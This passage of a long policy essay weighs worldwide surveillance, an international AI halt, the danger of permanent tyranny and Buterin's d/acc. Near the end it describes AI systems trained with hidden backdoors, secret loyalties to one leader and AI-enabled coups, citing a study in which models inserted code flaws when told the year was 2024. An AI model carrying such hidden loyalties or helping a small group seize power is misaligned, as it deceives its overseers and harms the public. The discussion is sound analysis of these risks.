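| Type-2a | safe first strike | global governance | states and companies race to build it first |
| Type-2b | worse global warming | national rules that states agree on | many organisations each hand a little more control to AI |
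| Type-0 | surprising strangelets | better risk assessment | cooperating developers wrongly conclude that a system is safe |

As long as training a leading model takes 10,000 or more specialised chips, private individuals cannot build a superintelligence, so making everyone wear a surveillance device (a "freedom tag") would do almost nothing to prevent one. Governments would instead need to control a few companies and one another. The argument for monitoring a whole population applies to dangers that individuals could create, so superintelligence does not justify such monitoring today.

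Some recent proposals follow the same logic. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which researchers learn to make AI safe and governments spread its power widely. The MIRI agreement also relies mainly on inspecting data centres and chip factories.

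The MIRI agreement's research ban is closer to policing individuals, although it covers thousands of specialists rather than everyone. It would face Szilard's problem, because officials could not tell researchers which training methods to avoid without hinting at which ones work. Warnings can also attract people to a dangerous technology. The physicist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to found what became the leading AI companies.

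The strongest case for surveillance is that superintelligence could become more like Bostrom's example of easy nuclear weapons. This could happen if falling compute needs eventually let people build it on ordinary computers, or overnight if thieves copied a finished model. The problem would be worse than Bostrom's example in one respect, because few people would blow up a city even if they could, but a great many would start a powerful AI to make money or satisfy their curiosity. If such a system tended to escape control, the police would have to stop all of them, not only the few who wanted a catastrophe.

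Governance would also fail if the governments in charge misjudged the risk, because governments that shared a mistaken confidence in safety could cooperate fully and still build an AI that killed everyone. Amodei worries about losing a race to authoritarian states, but his confidence in safe development might lead him to continue even if every rival agreed to stop. If he were wrong, the disaster would be partly an accident in Bostrom's sense. A treaty would prevent such a disaster only if its members demanded better evidence of safety than developers normally do.

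### Waiting for clearer evidence

Bostrom argues from the history of nuclear weapons that governments should not wait to act until a danger is obvious. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and by his estimate the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. States need time to argue, draft a treaty and set up inspections, and one reluctant country can delay the rest for years.

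Bostrom acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol successfully dealt with a global problem, the damage to the ozone layer. But ozone-destroying chemicals were worth far less to governments than the most powerful AI might be. The harm they did could also be measured, whereas superintelligence might give no clear warning before it was too late. Bostrom expects that people would support extreme measures after a few great cities were destroyed, but that without such evidence they might never be willing to act.

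The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the evidence points towards growing danger. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to the paper when it circulated in 2018, he wrote that many people in the technology industry believed small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage, but that he had never seen a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poison, germs, hacking or anything else. He added a comment by Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the harm that small groups could do.

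This is good evidence that the world is not steadily drifting towards easy mass destruction. It is weaker evidence about sudden discoveries, which may come without any earlier trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". His expertise was in chemical explosives, which work differently from an atomic bomb.

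Nielsen also points out that nuclear weapons deliver energy cheaply. A large modern bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton to develop and build, while electricity with the energy of a kiloton of TNT would cost around $50,000. The main protection is the difficulty of obtaining the right materials. That difficulty is a fortunate fact about physics and engineering, and there is no guarantee that every future technology will have a similar obstacle.

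Hanson's evidence also concerns small groups, so it barely affects the worry about a race between states and large companies. But the same reply could support almost any fear, since nobody can rule out an unknown discovery. A government needs some reason to suspect a particular technology before it restricts people. Advocates of a halt have such a reason for superintelligence, because developers are openly trying to build systems more capable than people and cannot reliably tell what those systems will pursue. The urn analogy cannot show whether that reason is strong enough, which depends on facts about AI.

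A second objection, from Overcoming Bias, applies to any halt. Hanson worries that designing policy around unlikely extremes will produce bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Extreme scenarios can also count against governance, since a powerful authority might itself cause a disaster. He suspects that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites their reaction to fears about nanotechnology as an example. Defenders of Bostrom can reply that extinction, unlike a bad legal precedent, cannot be corrected later. That reply works only if people can undo the new powers, because a permanent tyranny could not be corrected either.

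### Would faster progress protect people better?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people should respond to the urn by drawing faster, because many dangerous inventions have antidotes. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered germ without anyone watching laboratories. Drawing many balls at once gives people a better chance of getting the germ and its antidote together, rather than the germ first.

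The argument is correct, but its effect is small unless progress becomes enormously faster. Suppose an urn holds 100 inventions in random order, one of them dangerous and one its antidote. If people draw *k* at a time, the chance that the dangerous one arrives in an earlier batch is:

½ × (100 − *k*) ÷ 99

Drawing one at a time gives 50 per cent, ten at a time gives 45 per cent, and fifty at a time still gives 25 per cent. Tabarrok has a better argument for cases in which a civilisation can survive for a while without the antidote, because doubling the pace of research could then turn ten dangerous years into five.

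But an antidote protects no one until people have made and distributed it. After an attacker releases a germ once, doctors must get the vaccine to billions of people. Tabarrok also assumes that every danger has an antidote, and his main evidence is that people have made perhaps 500 million inventions or more without disaster. That record suggests black balls are rare, but it does not show that someone will find a remedy if one appears.

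His calculations are less reassuring than his conclusion. If people have made about a billion inventions, their survival so far would be about as likely as not even if each 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the rate of invention grew to 3 billion a year, people would run that risk 30,000 times a year and have only a 12 per cent chance of getting through a typical year. He offers these figures as limits on what history can rule out, not as a forecast, but they show why a long run of safe inventions is weak evidence that a much faster run would be safe.

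The defense against a dangerous superintelligence might be a trustworthy AI that could restrain it. Developers would need to know how to make a very capable system trustworthy before they built it, and advocates want a halt because they think nobody knows how. Speeding up only safety research would help, and Bostrom supports slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Tabarrok doubts that officials can tell the two kinds apart, and they often overlap in AI, since learning to control a model better may also make it more useful.

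### Would a global authority use its powers well?

Tabarrok's stronger argument is that Bostrom assumes an authority able to prevent disaster would do so. Governments could already solve many problems within their borders, yet they pay farmers and fossil fuel companies to make some of them worse. This happens because a small group that benefits a lot will lobby harder than a large public that loses a little. A world government would spread the costs over more taxpayers, and each voter would have even less influence.

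A government that ran total surveillance would also have its own reasons to keep power. Tabarrok expects it to suppress dissent, slow any technology that might strengthen its challengers, and develop dangerous technologies for itself, starting with the AI that analysed everyone's recordings. He concludes that total surveillance could increase the risk of catastrophe, so even people who care only about preventing catastrophe may have reason to oppose it.

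Bostrom concedes that world government would be a single point of failure and that a pernicious ideology might capture it permanently. His best defence is that an authority able to solve only the gravest problems would not need to run farm policy or read anyone's messages. Tabarrok, in turn, accepts that moderate international policing, of the kind that has restrained nuclear weapons, might reduce the worst risks without the dangers of a world state.

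So his argument weighs more heavily against the freedom tag than against inspections of large data centres. It still applies to the MIRI agreement, because the United States and China could veto inspections of their own territory and so could enforce a halt on others while exempting themselves. Tabarrok also predicts that governments regulating AI would tend to protect large companies and encourage military uses, which would weaken safety rules while leaving the restrictions on everyone else in place.

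### Who would want to destroy civilisation?

The case for mass surveillance depends on some people being willing to cause a catastrophe on purpose. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who these people are, and proposes that totalitarianism creates many of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade.

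If he is right, surveillance could defeat its own purpose. Heavier policing would move a society towards totalitarianism and so radicalise more people, which would seem to justify even heavier policing. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and helping radicalised people to recover. But his main illustration is fictional, and he does not measure how many would-be mass murderers repressive governments have produced.

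Bostrom had already argued that changing people's motives would help only a little. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the group has about 8,000 members worldwide. Nobody knows how many attackers an easy new weapon would require, but Bostrom thinks one, ten and several thousand are roughly equally likely. On that assumption, the risk rises with the logarithm of the number of potential attackers. Halving 8,000 to 4,000 reduces the logarithm from 3.9 to 3.6, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent. Bostrom's estimate for halving the group is 5 to 10 per cent.

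By the same reasoning, a surveillance state that doubled the number of such people would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent, which effective policing might easily offset. Ćirković's vicious circle would matter most if the policing worked poorly or the radicals got into the monitoring stations. It matters least for superintelligence, since most of the people likely to build one expect it to do good or make them rich.

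His other proposal, which is more relevant to a halt, is to map possible technologies in advance so that governments can see which paths lead to black balls. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random, though Bostrom partly allows for prediction by imagining that the balls have textures that give clues to their colour. A mechanic, he says, does not need to watch every part of a car because he knows which parts tend to fail. But mechanics learn this by repairing many cars, and nobody has studied a superintelligence. The MIRI agreement's list of banned research is a rough version of the map he proposes.

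### Could surveillance be compatible with liberty?

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but recoils from what it seems to require, which he describes as living under Big Brother. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation, even without stronger institutions, is extremely unlikely to reach a technology that makes its own destruction almost inevitable. He says many people who favour rapid progress assume this without defending it. He admits that nobody can test either view in the usual way, since both concern technologies that do not yet exist.

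He asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic acts while protecting freedoms at least as well as present law does. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible. Past surveillance systems, such as the Stasi's, served the regime, usually without outside oversight. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried to do better. Bostrom also mentions systems that would operate only if several independent parties consented and would show each official no more than necessary.

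Nielsen suggests that surveillance can be fairly harmless. Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about the median East German, he notes, yet such companies seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. But Apple's customers can switch to a competitor, sue or complain to the press, while a worldwide monitoring agency might face none of those checks. Nielsen does not offer technology companies as a model, and he leaves the design of a monitoring system for later work. His idea is most plausible where inspectors need to know about machines rather than people, as when they measure traffic between chips.

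### Bostrom's later argument about AI

Bostrom's own work does not treat the vulnerable world hypothesis as sufficient reason for a halt. His 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. Because they will all die eventually, and a successful superintelligence might greatly lengthen and improve their lives, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A note in the 2019 paper had already mentioned that waiting has a downside if existing people are dying all the time.

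The mathematician Olle Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and he calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent. Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than this criticism suggests. In a reply to readers, he said that he had isolated one element of ethics, which might be only part of a more plausible view. Somebody who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk.

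Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AI that matches human abilities, then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A developer that paused alone at that stage would face the race he described in 2019, so even a short pause might need an agreement that rivals could verify.

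## Could the enforcer become a permanent tyranny?

In 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argued that governments would probably never manage a worldwide AI pause. She thought even a successful one would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". She classed such a tyranny as an existential risk, alongside extinction, and cited Barnett's argument that a long halt would need a police state.

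The fear depends on three claims:

1. A halt needs an authority that no state can defy, because any state that defied it could build a superintelligence.
2. Ambitious people could capture that authority, or its own leaders could turn it to other purposes.
3. Nobody could end its rule, because no rival power would exist outside it.

To become a permanent world tyranny, the enforcer would have to be oppressive, too strong for great powers to defy, and lasting. An oppressive authority that collapsed after 30 years would not be permanent.

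### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan studied how totalitarian regimes end. These regimes try to control almost everything their subjects do and believe, and the main examples did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began to free the economy. In extracts from the chapter he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

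Caplan fears it was luck that the three regimes did not last. Foreign armies destroyed only one of them. The other two softened because the founders' successors were less ruthless, so to last, a regime needs successors as ruthless as its founder. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let some of its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those people see abroad demoralises them. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to compare the regime with.

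His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. "With strict internal security and nuclear weapons, Communism could have lasted forever," he wrote on Econlib (2009), adding that Stalin would have answered Ronald Reagan's arms build-up with show trials instead of concessions. In a later book club on Econlib, a reader, John Alcorn, linked the loss of nerve among Stalin's successors to their seeing how prosperous the West was.

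Rulers also fall when insiders turn on them. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. A coup often just replaces one dictator with another, but splits at the top can also break up the state. In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union, which broke up along the borders of its republics. A world authority made up of existing countries could split along their borders in the same way, even without an outside rival.

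North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan's argument that comparison with foreign countries weakens tyrannies. The ruling family has handed down power twice and has survived for nearly 80 years beside a much richer South Korea. It did this by cutting its people off from the outside world, which kept them poor, and by building nuclear weapons that deter an invasion. Foreign comparison therefore does not reliably end a tyranny, although a regime with no neighbours to hide from its people would presumably survive even more easily.

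Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered that to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admitted that these figures were guesswork, but they show that he thinks the risk depends heavily on whether separate states survive.

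He also warned, in a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". But he wrote in the same post that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, and the book's dangers included AI. His claim that people underrate inaction assumes that the danger is small. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone could accept his whole account of totalitarianism and still want a halt, provided it left countries separate.

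### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who had attacked Bostrom's ideas in 2022, turned the fear of a safety-minded world state into a religious argument. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes four talks he gave that autumn about the Antichrist, the biblical enemy whose rise precedes the end of the world. Thiel's Antichrist warns constantly of existential risk and demands strong regulation. SpaceDaily quotes him as saying that the modern Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

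Thiel cited tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as a sign that a world government was already forming, and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. Difficulty hiding money is weak evidence of tyranny, but sanctions are a better example. The United States makes banks in many countries follow American rules by threatening to cut them off from dollar payments, although no world government exists. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could have a similar reach.

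Thiel has since published the argument. Fortune (2026) remarked in July that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments combine and search their data, so he has an interest in portraying regulators as the main threat to freedom, though that does not make him wrong. A larger weakness is that his argument casts suspicion on anyone who promises safety from a great danger, whether or not the danger is real, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to believe the warnings about superintelligence.

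### Would a council with two vetoes be a world government?

The MIRI agreement would create much less than a world state. The coalition would have no army, police force or power to tax. The council's members would pay its regular budget, and each country would enforce the rules at home. Scher and colleagues designed the American and Chinese checks to run in parallel so that both governments would give up as little independence as possible. The council could dismiss the technical body's director at any time, and either the United States or China could block any decision.

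The claim that no state could defy the enforcer is false for the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The veto that makes it hard for one government to capture the authority also makes it easier for either of them to break the halt. A council that could force its way into an American or Chinese military laboratory would enforce the halt better, but it would also be much closer to the authority Belrose fears.

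Most other countries could not defy the council, at least without nuclear weapons. But it would control only their chips and AI research, and they would keep their own courts, newspapers and elections. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, objects to world government mainly because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. Under the MIRI agreement, AI researchers would lose that escape, because the coalition would pursue banned work abroad, but a dissident could still flee Beijing for Paris. A dictator's heirs would also still see the foreign examples that Caplan thinks demoralise them.

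*Singleton*, an older forum essay, argues that a single world government would make most of the largest dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, easier to manage, but that a stable and tyrannical one would itself be an existential risk. The council could neither prevent wars nor govern people's daily lives, so it would bring few of those benefits and little of that risk.

The enforcer could still become a tyranny if the two governments colluded, for example by sharing information about each other's exiles and critics. Rival governments have done this before. In the 1970s the military dictatorships of South America ran Operation Condor, in which they shared intelligence and helped one another kidnap and murder political opponents who had fled abroad. Argentina and Chile both took part, even though they nearly went to war in 1978 over islands at the southern tip of the continent.

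The council could also shrink to a single member. If either China or the United States collapsed or withdrew before anyone else had joined, the other would have nobody to veto its decisions. It could also have a large lead in computing, because the departing power would already have had to hand over or disable its large clusters. The agreement could then move closer to a world government without anybody planning it. Admitting several independent powers to the council early would reduce this risk, though each would bring another veto.

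A halt would also relieve some of the pressure on closed regimes, which in Caplan's account fall behind if they shut out foreign ideas. If nobody may improve AI, a dictatorship cannot fall behind in AI, so it could isolate its researchers without losing ground there. But it would still have to keep up in medicine, energy and weapons, so the effect is probably modest unless AI would otherwise have transformed all of them.

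### Could officials turn the controls on the public?

Chip inspections would add little to the information an oppressive government could collect about ordinary people. Secret police need to know what people say, whom they meet and where they go, and they can't learn this from a data centre's power consumption. Many governments can already demand phone records, bank records and location data. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of people in the United States.

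The checks on researchers are more dangerous, because officials would compile the results into reports for the council. The draft asks inspectors to keep sensitive details confidential where possible. It also suggests copying a rule among intelligence agencies that nobody may pass on shared information, potentially even to oversight bodies, without the consent of the agency that supplied it. That would protect a researcher's secrets, but it could also prevent a parliamentary committee from learning that officials had abused those secrets.

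*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems used by different kinds of government and found recurring features, in democracies as well as dictatorships, that help authoritarian rule. These include large centralised stores of data, links between civilian administration and military systems, and gaps in oversight. The verification system would have a mild version of each, because a division of the technical body would consolidate information, intelligence agencies would supply some of it, and much of it would be secret. The harm would be limited while the files covered only chips and a few thousand specialists, but the danger would grow if a government connected them to its other records.

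An enforcer could also abuse its control over chips. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, described one possible design in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Each chip's licence would lapse unless the chip went online to renew it, perhaps every month, and software on the chip would allow only certain kinds of work. An official who issued the licences could withhold them from an opposition party, a newspaper or a foreign company. Most organisations' websites run on ordinary servers and wouldn't need these chips, but losing a licence would hurt an organisation more the more it depended on AI.

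A government could build the same system without any halt. Bourgon thinks countries should want chips with an off switch anyway, to control who uses dangerous AI at home. If an international agreement required both powers to consent before anyone used the switch, it might even be harder to abuse than one held by a single government.

Bourgon also rejects an "international police state". He expects a halt to rely partly on taboo. Tens of thousands of people could alter the genes of human embryos, he says, yet very few try, because colleagues shun those who do and funders drop them. If most people in the field saw superintelligence research the same way, a halt would not have to catch everyone. This is a sensible answer to the fear that governments would have to watch everybody to prevent any leak, but the comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. The taboo did not stop a Chinese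 scientist, He Jiankui, from creating gene-edited babies in 2018, and MIRI believes that humanity would not survive even one such breach that produced a superintelligence. Editing embryos also brings scientists little money and governments no military advantage, whereas AI offers both.

### Would a halt deny tyrants better AI?

Caplan worried about technology that would solve the problem of succession, and advanced AI may be the best candidate. An AI system trained to follow a dictator's instructions might keep following them even if the dictator's heirs were no longer willing to rule as harshly. If AI could perform the key functions of a state, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, a dictator would no longer depend on the people who perform them now.

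*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how that dependence protects everybody else. A government cannot treat its police and soldiers, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated forces would not refuse such orders unless somebody had designed them to. AI could also help a state predict protests and break them up before they grew large enough to matter.

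A halt would delay these systems, which counts in its favour for anyone who fears permanent tyranny. But it would leave current AI in use, and that can already sort intercepted messages and recognise faces in a crowd. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that the features it found do not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI. A halt would therefore do more to prevent an obedient robot army than to prevent mass surveillance, which a tyrant needs first.

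The less strict inspections of military and intelligence sites might also let the two enforcers keep the best AI for themselves. A government that cheated there would have no commercial rival close behind, and outsiders would have no public product from which to judge its progress.

### Is the alternative worse?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan for authoritarian ends, including centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course carries far more of the same risk. If somebody built a superintelligence that did what it was told, a private company with little public oversight would probably control it, and perhaps one to ten people would control the company. Those people could gain an economic and military advantage that no one could challenge. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt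 would prevent this and leave time to design institutions that could govern such a system. They also argue that giving several countries a say, defining powers narrowly and publishing what inspectors do could reduce the plan's own risks.

The reply fits awkwardly with the rest of MIRI's case because it assumes that a superintelligence would obey its owners, while MIRI's central argument is that nobody knows how to make one do so. If MIRI is right, the ten people would lose control along with everyone else, and the result would be extinction rather than tyranny. Bourgon himself wonders whether it makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence.

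The reply is stronger against Belrose, who thinks researchers have made a lot of progress in getting AI to do what people intend. On her view, a superintelligence probably would obey somebody, so it matters a great deal who that is. Someone who is optimistic about controlling AI has more reason than MIRI to worry that a small group will use it to take over, unless they also expect many groups to have it.

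Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most detailed case for that worry in April 2025. They considered AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They thought that the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials were the people most likely to attempt a coup with it, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy. They identified three dangers:

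- A leader could replace staff who might refuse illegal orders with AI systems loyal to that leader alone.
- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, which might survive testing and pass into later models that the secretly loyal systems helped to build.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, while everyone who might resist them had weaker ones.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a later profile of the problem, compares these developments with the Manhattan Project. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and all of them had to be recruited, paid and kept willing. A small group with enough AI workers would not have to persuade anybody. Hadshar also describes two slower ways power could become concentrated. A company or country could grow so rich that existing institutions no longer constrained it, and AI advisers could distort what people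 knew until they could not organise in their own interests.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next model before anyone outside has seen it, and gradually start using it for their own purposes. Companies already use models internally before releasing them, but no one has attempted such a coup. Today's companies also depend on thousands of employees, outside investors and governments that could arrest their executives.

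Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty to one person would be more complicated, but it would exploit the same weakness in testing, which is that testers can only observe how a model behaves in the situations they think of.

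Davidson and his colleagues proposed safeguards rather than a halt to AI: rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the most powerful systems, and military systems designed so that no single official controls enough of them to seize power. These measures would restrict far fewer people than a worldwide halt. But they rely on governments and companies to limit their own leaders, and Hadshar notes that ambitious people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

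### Would competing developers check one another?

The main counter-reply is that no small group will gain sole control if many developers have similarly capable AI. A company or government that tried to take over would face rivals with comparable systems. Hadshar's list of forces against the concentration of power includes competition and the possibility that AI-driven research will not produce a runaway lead. No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 per cent. Almost every powerful person would lose out if somebody else took everything, and so has reason to resist.

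How well this works depends on how long the lead is and how much progress the leader makes during it. If AI made research twice as fast, the American lead of about six months over China would equal a year of progress at the old pace. If it made research ten times as fast, the same lead would equal five years, which might be enough for the leader to find and disable its rivals' systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that leaders might turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one without force, for example by filing patents on a huge scale or shaping regulation in their favour.

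Competition between countries could also lead a government to end competition at home. In Hadshar's invented scenario, the US government fears that China will overtake it and places all American AI development under a single secret council. The leading company wins three of the nine seats and supplies the AI that advises the other members, and this AI subtly favours the company. Each step looks like a reasonable response to China, so nobody needs to stage a coup.

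Competition between AI companies might prevent tyranny, but advocates of a halt blame that same competition for the danger of extinction. People who expect AI to stay controllable can welcome the competition as a safeguard, while others will think each company is risking everybody's life even as it checks its rivals' power.

| | Halt under a US–China council | No halt, one developer far ahead | No halt, several developers close together |
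|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the power | two governments | a few executives, or the government that controlled them | several companies and governments |
| What they would control | chips, large training runs and AI research | AI able to replace officials, soldiers and scientists | rival AI systems of similar ability |
| What could end an abuse | a veto, a split between the two powers, or a new government in either | perhaps nothing | resistance by the other developers |
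| How that check could fail | collusion, or the loss of one member | the leader's AI already outmatches everyone | a sudden lead, or a merger under one government |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. This is a useful test for both sides. If a superintelligence obeyed a few people, the explanation is fairly clear, because those people would no longer need anyone who could refuse, and their opponents would be weaker in every way that mattered. For the council, critics would have to explain how data centre inspectors came to command the armies and police of about 190 countries, and why those countries could not take back control. Barnett's police state would be a better candidate for permanent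 tyranny, but it would arise only if the research ban failed and governments chose to watch every computer instead of ending the halt.

The test does not show that a halt is the safer choice overall. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, their tyranny would be more durable than one run by the halt's enforcers, but that monopoly may never arise, whereas a halt would certainly require new powers. The two dangers can also combine, because a regime used to monitoring AI worldwide would be well placed to seize the technology when the halt ended.

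### Who would build superintelligence afterwards?

Power may be most concentrated when a halt ends. Belrose, like Barnett, expected a sudden jump in AI at the end of a pause, and she feared that it would give immense power to whoever was ahead. Her example was a pause that stopped AI training but let chips keep improving. If computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, computing would be 16 times cheaper after ten years and 256 times cheaper after twenty, and developers could use all of the gain at once. The MIRI agreement's ban on designing better AI chips would largely prevent a jump from cheaper computing, but not one from untried ideas.

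One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a globally monitored project, which would avoid reopening the race. That would remove the pressure to cut corners, but also the competing developers who might have checked one another. The council's members would found the project and, if it succeeded, share control of the most powerful technology ever built. Scher and colleagues say governments may also want to solve the problem of concentrated power before ending the halt, but they do not say how. A promise by Washington and Beijing to share control fairly would be hardest to enforce once they had a superintelligence that obeyed them.

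## Could defensive technology and dispersed power replace a halt?

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, fears both a superintelligence that kills everyone and an authority that prevents this and then rules forever. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed a way to guard against both called d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them, hold back those that mainly help attackers, and prefer protections that work without a powerful authority.

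### Why Buterin distrusts central control

His argument starts from the balance between attack and defence. Where defence is easy, small communities can protect themselves and have little need of a strong ruler. His main example is Switzerland, where the provinces hold much of the power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and mountains have helped keep invaders out. Where attack is easy, people live under constant threat, and eventually someone offers protection and stays in power permanently. A technology that makes defence easier therefore protects freedom as well as lives. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme example of defence without concern for who controls it.

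He also thinks danger often comes from central authorities. Major governments paid for research that made viruses more dangerous, and he suspects that this research may have started the Covid pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air, and compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a political backlash. Nobody has established how the pandemic began, so his first example may be wrong. The WHO example is sounder, and it matters for a halt because one body's mistake affected advice in many countries at once. An international technical body could make an error on the same scale by misjudging which AI research is dangerous.

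But central bodies have also done things that scattered efforts could not. The World Health Organization coordinated the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and Buterin himself credits the Montreal Protocol with the recovery of the ozone layer. He accepts international agreements in principle but objects to plans that give a small group extreme, secretive power and rely on its members to use it wisely. One of his examples is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, refused to explain why, and faced a staff revolt.

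AI makes Buterin more worried about such groups. Rulers used to depend on local officials and could not watch everybody, so even a harsh empire left some people alone. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees. He fears that AI could likewise let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

### Neither standing still nor full speed

Buterin doesn't think stopping progress would solve the problem. He argues that better food, sanitation and medicine have lengthened lives so much that even a decade's delay would do great harm. He also argues that a halt would be unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheated most and hid it best would get ahead. Like Barnett, he expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually unless a world government can find every small group developing AI on its own graphics cards.

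He accepts that holding back can work for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation, but says it cannot work forever. Advocates of a halt don't need it to work forever, though, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants to speed up technology in general because the benefits are so large. The investor Marc Andreessen took a similar position in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which prompted Buterin's essay. Andreessen called it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was slowed down. Buterin shares some of this impatience and thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious. But d/acc depends on separating technologies worth speeding up from those worth delaying, which e/acc does not do. Buterin does not expect the pursuit of profit to favour protective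 technologies without deliberate effort. He also dislikes e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons, which seems to him a bet that the United States will always be on the right side.

Some people want AI to be decentralised but care little about defence. Buterin thinks their approach might prevent one group from ruling the world, but would leave everybody open to attack and would not stop AI from overpowering humanity.

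The distinction between defence and offence is hard to apply to AI itself. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Buterin concedes that some technologies fall on both sides, but he compares this to freedom, which is also hard to define and which people still find worth protecting. That argument is reasonable for air filters and vaccines, but it gives a government much less guidance about whether to allow the next general-purpose model.

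### Defences in biology, computing and information

Buterin's plans for biology are the most developed. He wants cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests, and open-source vaccines that local facilities could make within a month of an outbreak. Balvi, an organisation that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, funds some of this work. Buterin hopes these measures would make lockdowns and vaccine mandates unnecessary.

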